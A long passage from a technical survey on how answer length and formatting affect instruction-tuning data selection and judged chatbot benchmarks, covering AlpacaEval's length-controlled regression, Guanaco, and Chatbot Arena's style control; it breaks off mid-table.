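It's also unclear how much the choice of long answers mattered once GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. Reflection-tuning, an earlier project by other researchers, used ChatGPT to rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Tuning Llama 2 7B on those gave a win rate of 5.93%, compared with 6.00% for the rewritten thousand. That supports using small datasets, but showing that the length rule helped would require rewriting a thousand random examples too. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) also found on AlpacaEval 2.0 that rewriting answers improved training data more than filtering them did, though it notes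 that the differences between its baselines were small.

### Selecting by AlpaGasus's quality score

AlpaGasus selects examples by ChatGPT's accuracy scores, which would seem more sensible than selecting by length. The two selections share almost no examples. Most of Alpaca's thousand longest answers scored 3.5, well below AlpaGasus's threshold of 4.5.

ChatGPT rated these answers mediocre, yet GPT-4 preferred the model trained on them. This may be because ChatGPT was scoring only accuracy. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 was also less swayed by length when it judged only accuracy. A long answer also has more room for mistakes, so a filter for accuracy may tend to keep short, safe answers.

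Zhao and colleagues also compared AlpaGasus's full set of about 9,000 examples with the 9,000 longest. GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on the longest answers on all five test sets. Even the model tuned on only the longest thousand beat the one tuned on AlpaGasus's 9,000. On the multiple-choice tests, where longer answers couldn't raise the score, the two Llama 2 7B models tuned on a thousand examples did about equally well.

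With Evol-Instruct, where the original answers were better, the result depended on the test. In direct comparisons, the model tuned on the thousand longest answers had a small lead over the model tuned on the thousand with the highest quality scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model tuned on the highest-scoring answers did slightly better, with a win rate of 4.32% against 4.09%, and its answers were 38% shorter.

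Chen and colleagues found that more data still helped within their filtered set. GPT-4 preferred a model tuned on all 9,000 examples to ones tuned on 3,000 or 6,000, and about 6,000 were needed to match a model tuned on the full Alpaca set. When they lowered the required score to 4.0, they kept 39,000 examples and lost most of the benefit. They also filtered Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, down to 2,996, and GPT-4 preferred a model tuned on those to one tuned on all of Dolly. Filtering out bad examples therefore seems useful, but these comparisons did not control for length.

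### The same recipe with length-controlled win rates

Zhao and colleagues report only raw AlpacaEval win rates. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) later tried the longest-thousand recipe on Mistral 7B v0.2 and reported both raw and length-controlled win rates. They used versions of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, so their models aren't the same as those of Zhao and colleagues.

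Their own method, SkillMix, has GPT-4 Turbo list the skills needed to answer people's requests, then write examples that each combine two of them. The version in the table uses skills drawn from Alpaca examples.

| Training set | Answers by | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 1,000 | GPT-4 | 12.75% | 10.09% |
| Random 5,200 | GPT-4 | 8.70% | 11.10% |
| SkillMix, 1,000 | GPT-4 | 13.29% | 15.01% |
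| Longest 1,000 | GPT-4 Turbo | 35.23% | 19.62% |
| Random 1,000 | GPT-4 Turbo | 20.85% | 23.48% |
| SkillMix, 1,000 | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.87% | 27.48% |

The longest examples gave a higher raw win rate than the random ones but a lower length-controlled win rate. With GPT-4's answers, the length-controlled gap was only one point, which could be chance, and the random set was larger. The 5,000 longest examples did even worse, at 8.92%. With GPT-4 Turbo's answers, both sets had 1,000 examples, and the random set led by almost four points.

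This is the clearest evidence that length helped the recipe win. It doesn't quite prove that the longest answers were worse training data, since the correction can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves. On WildBench, which uses more varied requests from real users, the longest thousand still scored higher than the random 5,200 (−63 against −74, where 0 means level with the reference model), but that version of the score had no correction for length. On MT-Bench the two were nearly equal, at 6.88 and 6.86.

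Short training answers can lower a model's win rate even when the score controls for length. Kaur and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in a 2,000-example SkillMix set with one-paragraph answers. The model's average answer length fell from 2,817 to 1,746 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 31.6% to 23.9%. The longer answers may have had more useful content, or the correction may have removed only part of the judge's bias.

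Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) also found this kind of reversal in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, where they tuned Llama 2 13B on 5,000 examples from Evol-Instruct. Tuning on the longest answers gave a raw win rate of 5.86%, compared with 4.91% for a method that avoids examples too similar to those already picked. With length controlled, the longest answers had the lower win rate, 7.04% compared with 9.55%.

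Yang and colleagues also tested the models on IFEval, which a program scores. The model tuned on the thousand longest Alpaca answers fully satisfied 19.4% of requests. Models tuned on the same number of examples chosen by Yang and colleagues' own methods reached 23.5% and 26.8%. The model tuned on all of Alpaca, which Zhao and colleagues' judges had liked least, reached 36.2%.

To explain why long answers work as training data, Yang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. They counted the features that each text activated and found that the count had a correlation of 0.92 with text length. They take this as support for the idea that longer answers contain more to learn, but padding could also activate extra features.

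### Random and length-matched baselines since 2025

Preference judging is still common in research on selecting data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the same five test sets as Zhao and colleagues, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, and compares models tuned on a selected tenth of a dataset with one tuned on all of it. The score is calculated by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of requests and adding one, so any preference the judge has for longer answers directly affects it.

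Methods for selecting training examples can favor long answers even when they don't measure length. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), a popular score, compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the instruction. Selecting by IFD keeps the examples where the instruction helps only a little. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared the lengths of answers chosen by several methods, each of which selected 10,000 examples. Answers selected by IFD averaged 317 tokens, compared with 193 for the paper's own method and about 178 for two others. A model tuned on examples selected by IFD may therefore have some of the same advantage with judges as one tuned on the longest answers.

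*ProDS* (2025) tested length more directly by rebuilding a selected 5% of Alpaca with the longest answers available while keeping the same mix of subjects. Performance hardly changed, even though the test set slightly favored shorter answers. This suggests that some of the effect of choosing long answers comes from the subjects and kinds of request that tend to get long answers.

Instruction length also matters. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects examples that activate many different groups of neurons, which favors long instructions. Its selected set improved results by 5.10%, while a random set matched only on instruction length improved them by 2.28%, almost half as much. The comparison did not match answer length, the control that would matter most for a judge's length bias.

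Random baselines remain useful because selection doesn't always improve results enough to justify the effort. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that its method's advantage over a balanced random sample was largest when it selected less data. This is encouraging for tuning on small datasets, where each example matters more.

In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) provide the most useful recent comparison for the longest-answer rule. They tuned two newer base models on about 2,600 examples, 5% of a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, and scored them with both answer keys and judges. Their own method, also called T-SHIRT, refines IFD by counting only the words that depend most on the instruction. In the table, "other tests" is the average of the five answer-key benchmarks other than GSM8K, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

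| Base model | Training set | GSM8K | Other tests | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 32.8% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random 5% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Longest 5% | 51.3% | 60.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | T-SHIRT 5% | 53.8% | 62.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Full | 77.1% | 64.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random 5% | 33.1% | 66.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Longest 5% | 84.6% | 67.4% | 19.2% |
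| Qwen 2.5 7B | T-SHIRT 5% | 87.2% | 67.5% | 19.0% |

Here, models tuned on the longest answers beat those tuned on random ones even with length controlled, the opposite of what Kaur and colleagues found. On Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark, with style controlled, the longest answers gave a higher score with Llama (6.8% to 5.5%) and a slightly lower one with Qwen (14.3% to 14.7%). Whether selecting the longest answers still helps after correcting for length seems to depend on the base model and the benchmark.

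The maths scores are more surprising because no judge was involved. Llama solved 51% of the problems after tuning on the longest answers and only 31–33% after tuning on random examples or the full set. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Plausibly, long answers show their working more often, and a model that learns to do the same makes fewer mistakes. Qwen's drop to 33% with random examples is harder to interpret, since it scored 77% after tuning on the full set, which has the same mix of answer lengths. The drop may reflect a problem with answer format rather than lost ability.

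On the five other tests, training on the longest answers beat training on random ones by only about a point, so the large benefit was specific to maths. Length also complicates the selection of maths data, but *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that for reasoning data, the length of each step is a far bigger problem than the length of the whole answer.

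## Guanaco and length-controlled AlpacaEval

Guanaco is a family of chatbots from May 2023. Its developers tuned it on about 9,000 conversations, and GPT-4 scored the largest version almost level with ChatGPT. In March 2024 AlpacaEval switched to length-controlled win rates, and the smaller Guanaco models fell in its rankings.

### Guanaco's 99.3%

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) built Guanaco to demonstrate a way to tune large models with less memory. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the base model's parameters in compressed form. It cut the GPU memory needed to tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from more than 780 GB with ordinary tuning to less than 48 GB, so a single professional GPU could do the job in 24 hours.

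The conversations came from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced project whose guidelines forbade the use of GPT models. Guanaco, unlike Alpaca and Vicuna, was therefore not trained to imitate an OpenAI model. Where contributors had written several replies to the same message, the researchers kept the top-ranked one.

Guanaco's headline figure comes from the same 80-question test as Vicuna's "more than 90%" claim, and both are percentages of ChatGPT's total score. Guanaco-65B reached 99.3%, Vicuna-13B 94.9% and a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on Alpaca's data 70.7%. GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer it read first. Guanaco scored 101.9% when its answer came first and 96.7% when it came second, and the published figure is the average. Its margin of error is 4.4 points, so its range overlaps with Vicuna's.

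Dettmers and colleagues thought absolute scores were too vague and recommended direct comparisons instead. The table shows Elo ratings from their tournaments.

| Model | People, 80 prompts | GPT-4, same 80 prompts | GPT-4, 953 OpenAssistant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
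| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

People preferred Guanaco-65B to ChatGPT, and GPT-4 rated the two about equal on the larger set of prompts. But people rated Guanaco-7B only 13 points below Guanaco-65B, while GPT-4 rated it 143 points below. The smaller model scored 36.6% on MMLU and the larger one 62.2%, so either the 80 prompts required little knowledge or the crowd workers didn't notice when it was missing.

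The paper's abstract warns that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy enough to measure performance accurately. Human judges agreed moderately with one another (kappa = 0.42), and GPT-4 agreed less with the human majority (kappa = 0.25). When the researchers themselves compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B, they disagreed in many cases about which was better.

The QLoRA paper also describes a search for failures in Guanaco. When the prompt was to factorize 1833, Guanaco's response stated that the number was prime and then gave factors that multiply to 306. The paper's correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, since the factors are 3, 13 and 47. Guanaco's answers to obscure factual questions were unreliable but still sounded confident.

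Tuning made little difference to scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge. The untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.4%, slightly more than Guanaco. Tuning on FLAN v2, a large collection of academic tasks, raised the score to 63.9%, but the resulting model scored only 48.4% of ChatGPT's total on the Vicuna prompts. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that a model does well on whichever benchmark most resembles its tuning data. These results are good evidence that tuning on 9,000 suitable examples can produce a better chat model than tuning on a far larger unsuitable set, but they are little evidence of whether Guanaco was as capable as ChatGPT.

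A larger test, the first version of AlpacaEval, soon showed a clear gap between Guanaco-65B and ChatGPT. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, and AlpacaEval's documentation lists win rates of 71.8% for Guanaco-65B and 86.1% for ChatGPT. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates imply that ChatGPT would beat Guanaco about 71% of the time. Neither this test nor the earlier one corrected for length.

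### The regression behind the correction

AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that length affected judgments. When two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, their GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for an individual human annotator.

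AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because people showed a similar preference. They changed their minds once the public leaderboard had given model builders a reason to make their models' answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

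They use a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win by adding up separate influences. For one model's answer to one instruction, the formula is

log-odds of a win = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

The model term, θ, is the model's general strength compared with the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. It is the same for every instruction.

In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Dividing d by s puts the differences on a common scale, and tanh then maps the result to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the reference gets 0.76, two gets 0.96 and three gets 0.995, so each further increase in length has less effect. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, sets how strongly the judge's verdicts vary with length.

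The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. γ is an instruction's difficulty for the reference model, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this comparison. Dubois and colleagues write θ and ψ as differences between the two models' values, but the reference model never changes, so one number is enough for each.

Fitting takes two stages. In the first, the researchers pool the verdicts on more than 120 models, hold ψ at 1 and estimate γ for each of the 805 instructions. In the second, they keep those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model from its own 805 verdicts. They choose the values that best predict the judge's preferences, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise. Because the second stage fits each model separately, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

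To correct for length, the researchers set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of a win for each instruction, and average the 805 results.

Suppose for one instruction θ is −2.4 and the instruction term is −0.3. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, and φ is 0.66, so the length term is 0.66 × 0.76, or about +0.5. The total is −2.2, which gives a 10% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −2.7 and the chance is about 6.3%.

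If the same model had written an answer one standard deviation shorter than the reference, the length term would be −0.5 and the model would have a 3.9% chance of winning. The correction would raise that to the same 6.3%. The effect in percentage points is largest for evenly matched models. For example, removing a length term of +0.5 lowers a 50% chance of winning to 38%.

This construction keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, and if A scores 30% against B, then B scores 70% against A.

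### Guanaco and the terser small models

The table shows models from the bottom of the leaderboard in March 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% | −7 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 1,727 | 2.0% | 2.1% | −1 |
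| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 478 | 2.1% | 4.0% | +2 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia-12B | 726 | 1.8% | 3.3% | +3 |

Guanaco-13B lost only half a percentage point but fell 12 places, mostly because models with shorter answers rose past it. Guanaco-7B fell seven places even though its score didn't change. Falcon-7B-Instruct, whose answers were about a third as long, moved from below both Guanaco models to above them. Alpaca-7B did the same, rising from 2.6% to 5.9%. On the Vicuna prompts, Dettmers and colleagues had found the opposite order, with Guanaco-7B at 87.0% of ChatGPT's total and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at 64.4%.

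Guanaco's answers were shorter on average than GPT-4 Turbo's, which makes it hard to attribute its wins to length alone. A correction based only on averages would have raised Guanaco-13B's score. The regression works instruction by instruction, so the model's few wins may have come mostly where it happened to write more than the reference. Alternatively, its longest answers may often have been bad, which would make φ negative. Dubois and colleagues don't discuss the case.

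These win rates are also tiny, so the raw order of the five models is uncertain. With 805 yes-or-no verdicts, a win rate of 3% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. AlpacaEval 2.0 reduces this error somewhat by recording the judge's probability instead of a verdict. The regression adds more uncertainty because it estimates φ from the results of a model that almost always loses.

Higher on the leaderboard, where the numbers are more reliable, the changes were large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained on preference data tended to write more, and their scores fell. One version of Mistral that averaged 2,616 characters dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, whether or not their developers intended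 it.

### How well the correction worked

Dubois and colleagues first checked length control by telling several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. If length control works, these instructions should affect the score less. The table shows how far each model's win rate moved between concise and detailed answers.

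| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. Averaged over the models, the spread between concise, ordinary and detailed answers fell from about 25% of the win rate to 10%.

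The length correction did much less for some of the other models. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by giving detailed answers, compared with 15 before the correction. For Alpaca-7B the correction made no real difference, since asking for detail instead of brevity raised its raw win rate by 45% and its length-controlled win rate by 51%. Alpaca is the model in the table most like the small-data models in this literature, so the improvement for GPT-4 Turbo may not carry over to them.

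Some change should remain, though, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful, and a fair judge would mark it down for that. Hu and colleagues, who match answers by length instead of using a regression, attribute most of the effect of length to the extra information in longer answers.

As a second check, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, and the typical gap between a model's positions on the two leaderboards fell from about four places to about two. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

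Two simpler corrections also helped. The first averages the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the reference with its win rate where it wrote less, and gave a correlation of 0.95. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference, and gave 0.96. With either correction, asking the model to be brief or detailed changed the score more than it did with the regression.

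As judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked the same five models in the same order, even though their scores differed. Mistral Large, for example, scored 28.2% when Claude was the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself.

### What a length correction can get wrong

Subtracting the length term is fair only if length has no value of its own. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable way for a model to influence the judge, but φ will be positive whether a model's longer answers win through padding or useful detail, and the correction subtracts the effect of both.

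Separating length bias from real differences in quality requires an independent measure of quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) had one for the automatic scorer it used in reinforcement learning, because each of its 16,384 sample answers was known to be right or wrong. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of the answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this drop reflected a fall in accuracy, from 0.92 to 0.14, rather than bias. The paper therefore estimated the length trend separately among correct and incorrect answers, and subtracted only that. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so nobody can do the same with its verdicts.

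A more technical problem arises when a model's answers are nearly always much shorter than the reference answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

In the extreme case where every answer is so short that tanh is about −1, the model and length terms always add up to θ − φ, and the verdicts determine only that total. If it is −3.8, θ could be −3.0 and φ 0.8, which would mean the model is fairly good and loses partly because its answers are short. Or θ could be −3.8 and φ 0, which would mean the model is simply weak. Both fit the data equally well, but the length-controlled win rate is 4.7% in the first case and 2.2% in the second. The penalty on large values would decide between them, and that penalty has nothing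 to do with how good the answers are.

Falcon-7B-Instruct is probably not that extreme, but its answers averaged less than a quarter of the length of the reference answers. Its 4.0% is an estimate of how it would do with answers four times as long as it usually wrote, and at that length a small model might well start to repeat itself or invent things. The same doubt applies to any model tuned on very short examples. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting such models for longer and shorter answers, which would provide the missing data.

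Length is the only aspect of style that AlpacaEval corrects for. When only one of two answers contained a list, AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge preferred that answer 69% of the time, and people preferred it 61% of the time. Controlling for length removes some of this advantage, to the extent that longer answers contain more lists, but a model can still gain from better formatting at the same length. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features, and Chatbot Arena's version includes several formatting features.

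None of these questions can be settled with the 0.98 correlation, because Arena itself records preferences. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy. A correlation across 38 models of very different ability is also a poor guide to close comparisons, such as between two versions of the same base model tuned on different sets of a thousand examples.

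### Stating a word limit in the prompt

An alternative is to tell the model how long its answer may be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that many requests have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages, and a judge has to guess which the user wanted.

"Following Length Constraints in Instructions" added a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. For each instruction, the limit was the length of the shortest answer from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer also served as the reference. A model's answer lost automatically if it was over the limit. Otherwise, GPT-4 compared it with the reference without seeing the limit. A model therefore couldn't win by writing a longer answer than the reference.

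Many leading models of the time often exceeded the limit. The last column of the table shows each model's win rate divided by the share of its answers that stayed within the limit.

| Model | Ordinary AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Broke the word limit | Win rate with limits | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 55.0% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
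| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 32.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

Llama 3 70B ranked first when the instructions set word limits, mainly because it obeyed them. Among answers that stayed within the limit, the six models ranked in the same order as on length-controlled AlpacaEval. This agreement is some reassurance about the regression, since the two methods deal with length in completely different ways. But the comparison is imperfect, because each model kept to the limit on a different set of instructions and the same kind of judge decided both results.

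Obeying a length limit is easy to teach with a fairly small dataset. The researchers took 3,200 examples from OpenAssistant, the source of Guanaco's training data, and tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the preferred answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected ones. The resulting model broke the limit 65.8% of the time. They then built 5,954 more pairs with a stated limit, and marked a previously preferred answer as rejected if it was too long. Adding these pairs to the training cut violations to 7.1% and raised the win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%.

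Nearly all of that gain came from avoiding automatic losses. Among answers within the limit, the win rate rose only from about 13% to 15%. The preference score tripled without much improvement in the answers, although following a length instruction is a useful skill.

The researchers also tested the length-controlled win rate by giving a version of Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way, different word limits. Its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval varied from 23% to 29%. Part of this variation may be because the shorter answers had to leave out useful content. Even so, a six-point difference between two small models could come entirely from their usual answer lengths.

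Word limits avoid the regression's guesswork because the model writes an answer of the required length and can plan it. But the result then depends on the chosen limit, since a model that is excellent at 150 words might be poor at 600. The researchers also tested only maximum lengths, not minimum ones. Setting several limits and reporting compliance with them separately from quality would be the most informative way to compare models tuned on small datasets.

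### Use in 2026

Researchers still report length-controlled win rates. *SP^2DPO* (January 2026), a paper on training with preference pairs, reports them alongside raw win rates. Others have used the regression for different tests. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, used it to compare answers tailored to individual users.

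Some newer work uses Arena-Hard-v2, a judged benchmark with its own length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026) used it to test ways of limiting answer length during reinforcement learning. After the correction, the paper's method scored 17.3 on hard prompts and training on quality alone scored 16.6, with overlapping margins of error.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has become hard to repeat exactly. Its judge, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, became unavailable on 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. The reference answers still exist, but anyone testing a new model needs a substitute judge, so the score isn't strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are possible substitutes, though OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027.

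A new judge also requires a new regression, because GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts determined the length coefficients and the difficulty of each instruction. This matters more now that some judges penalize padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found. The formula can handle such judges, since φ can be negative, but coefficients fitted to GPT-4 Turbo would correct their verdicts in the wrong direction. The benchmark can also still be gamed, so a high score needs support from other tests.

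## Chatbot Arena with length and formatting controlled

AlpacaEval's length correction uses judgments from a single model. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people, and in August 2024 LMSYS published a way to separate the effects of length and formatting from those votes. Most models on Arena are large commercial ones, so the results show what people like in an answer but don't re-test models such as LIMA.

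### Four style terms in the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four terms for differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ordinary scores:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

Here a and b are the models' strengths. The four features compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS fits the coefficients, γ₁ to γ₄, together with the strengths. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by strength alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies the same method to the judged benchmark Arena-Hard and sums up the question as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

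Each feature is a relative difference:

feature = normalize[(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)]

For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, the fraction is 20/60, or 0.33. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, it is 20/1,020, or 0.02. The smaller fraction makes sense for length, since a reader would barely notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer. The method works less well for formatting. If only one answer has bold text, the fraction is 1 whether that answer has one bold phrase or thirty.

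AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena uses the same coefficients for all models. Arena's length coefficient is estimated from variation between prompts. It goes up if a model beats the same rival more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with the rival's. The best models' tendency to write at length doesn't by itself raise the coefficient, because each model's strength already accounts for how often it usually wins.

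### Why lists matter less once length is included

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

The units are standard deviations across all votes, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that uses Arena's method. If two models are equally strong and one answer is one standard deviation longer, the log-odds that the longer answer wins are 0.249, which is a 56% chance. This is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale. The same difference in lists gives a chance of only 50.8%.

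An effect of this size can change which model wins a close comparison. If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival and its answers are always one standard deviation longer, its log-odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting the length effect of 0.249 leaves 0.156, or a 54% chance of winning.

The list coefficient is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. Adding formatting hardly changes the length coefficient, and LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor.

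Length matters less in some other data. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. With no other style features in the regression, a one-standard-deviation lead in lists went with 16.8% higher odds of winning. This fell to 6.6% when the regression included other kinds of formatting, and to a statistically insignificant 1.7% when it also included length and language. The figure for bold text fell from 27% to 11%, still more than the 8.3% for length. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Arena's coefficients, because they are based on absolute differences instead of relative ones.

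Huang and colleagues' estimates changed even between two rounds of the same study. The coefficient for bold text was 0.223 in the first round and −0.007 in the second, while the one for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. The rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 usable votes, so these estimates are rough. More votes would help, but long answers, lists and bold text occur together so often that their effects are hard to separate.

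### Which models rose and fell

The table shows some of the changes on LMSYS's overall leaderboard in August 2024. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, latest version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
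| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Before the correction, the smaller models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With length and formatting controlled, both dropped well below it. The new order matched what some users already suspected; LMSYS had introduced the method by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. This agreement doesn't prove the new order is more accurate, because LMSYS had no answer key to check it against.

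Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, and controlling for length alone raised it two, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank also depends on how its style differs from its rivals'. Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less formatting than they did but wrote only slightly shorter answers.

On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd into a tie for 1st. GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th. In LMSYS's tables, Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and gained one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially.

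### Emoji and tone

The Arena team, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). A Gemini model labelled the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

Those win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. The regression accounts for both, and its coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The coefficient for length was still much larger, at 0.238, and the one for emoji was close to zero. So cheerful answers probably won mostly because stronger models wrote them or because they were longer. Even so, controlling for style and tone together noticeably lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama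 4 Maverick, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects requests for harshness, such as "Roast me". In those cases, tone is part of the answer's quality, and correcting for it could penalize a model for following instructions.

Tone can also be confounded with correctness, as in LMArena's sample answers. The neutral sample is a failed attempt at a word puzzle, and the negative one says that a girl whose three brothers each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one. A few samples can't show how common this is, but if neutral and negative answers are wrong more often, the regression will attribute some of the voters' dislike of errors to tone.

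### Scale's leaderboard and Arena's current default

The data company Scale AI runs its own style-controlled leaderboard, described in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare that model's answer with another model's, with both names hidden. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

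Scale adjusts for each answer's length, number of formatting elements and loading time. The table shows how each adjustment changed a model's rank among 13.

| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
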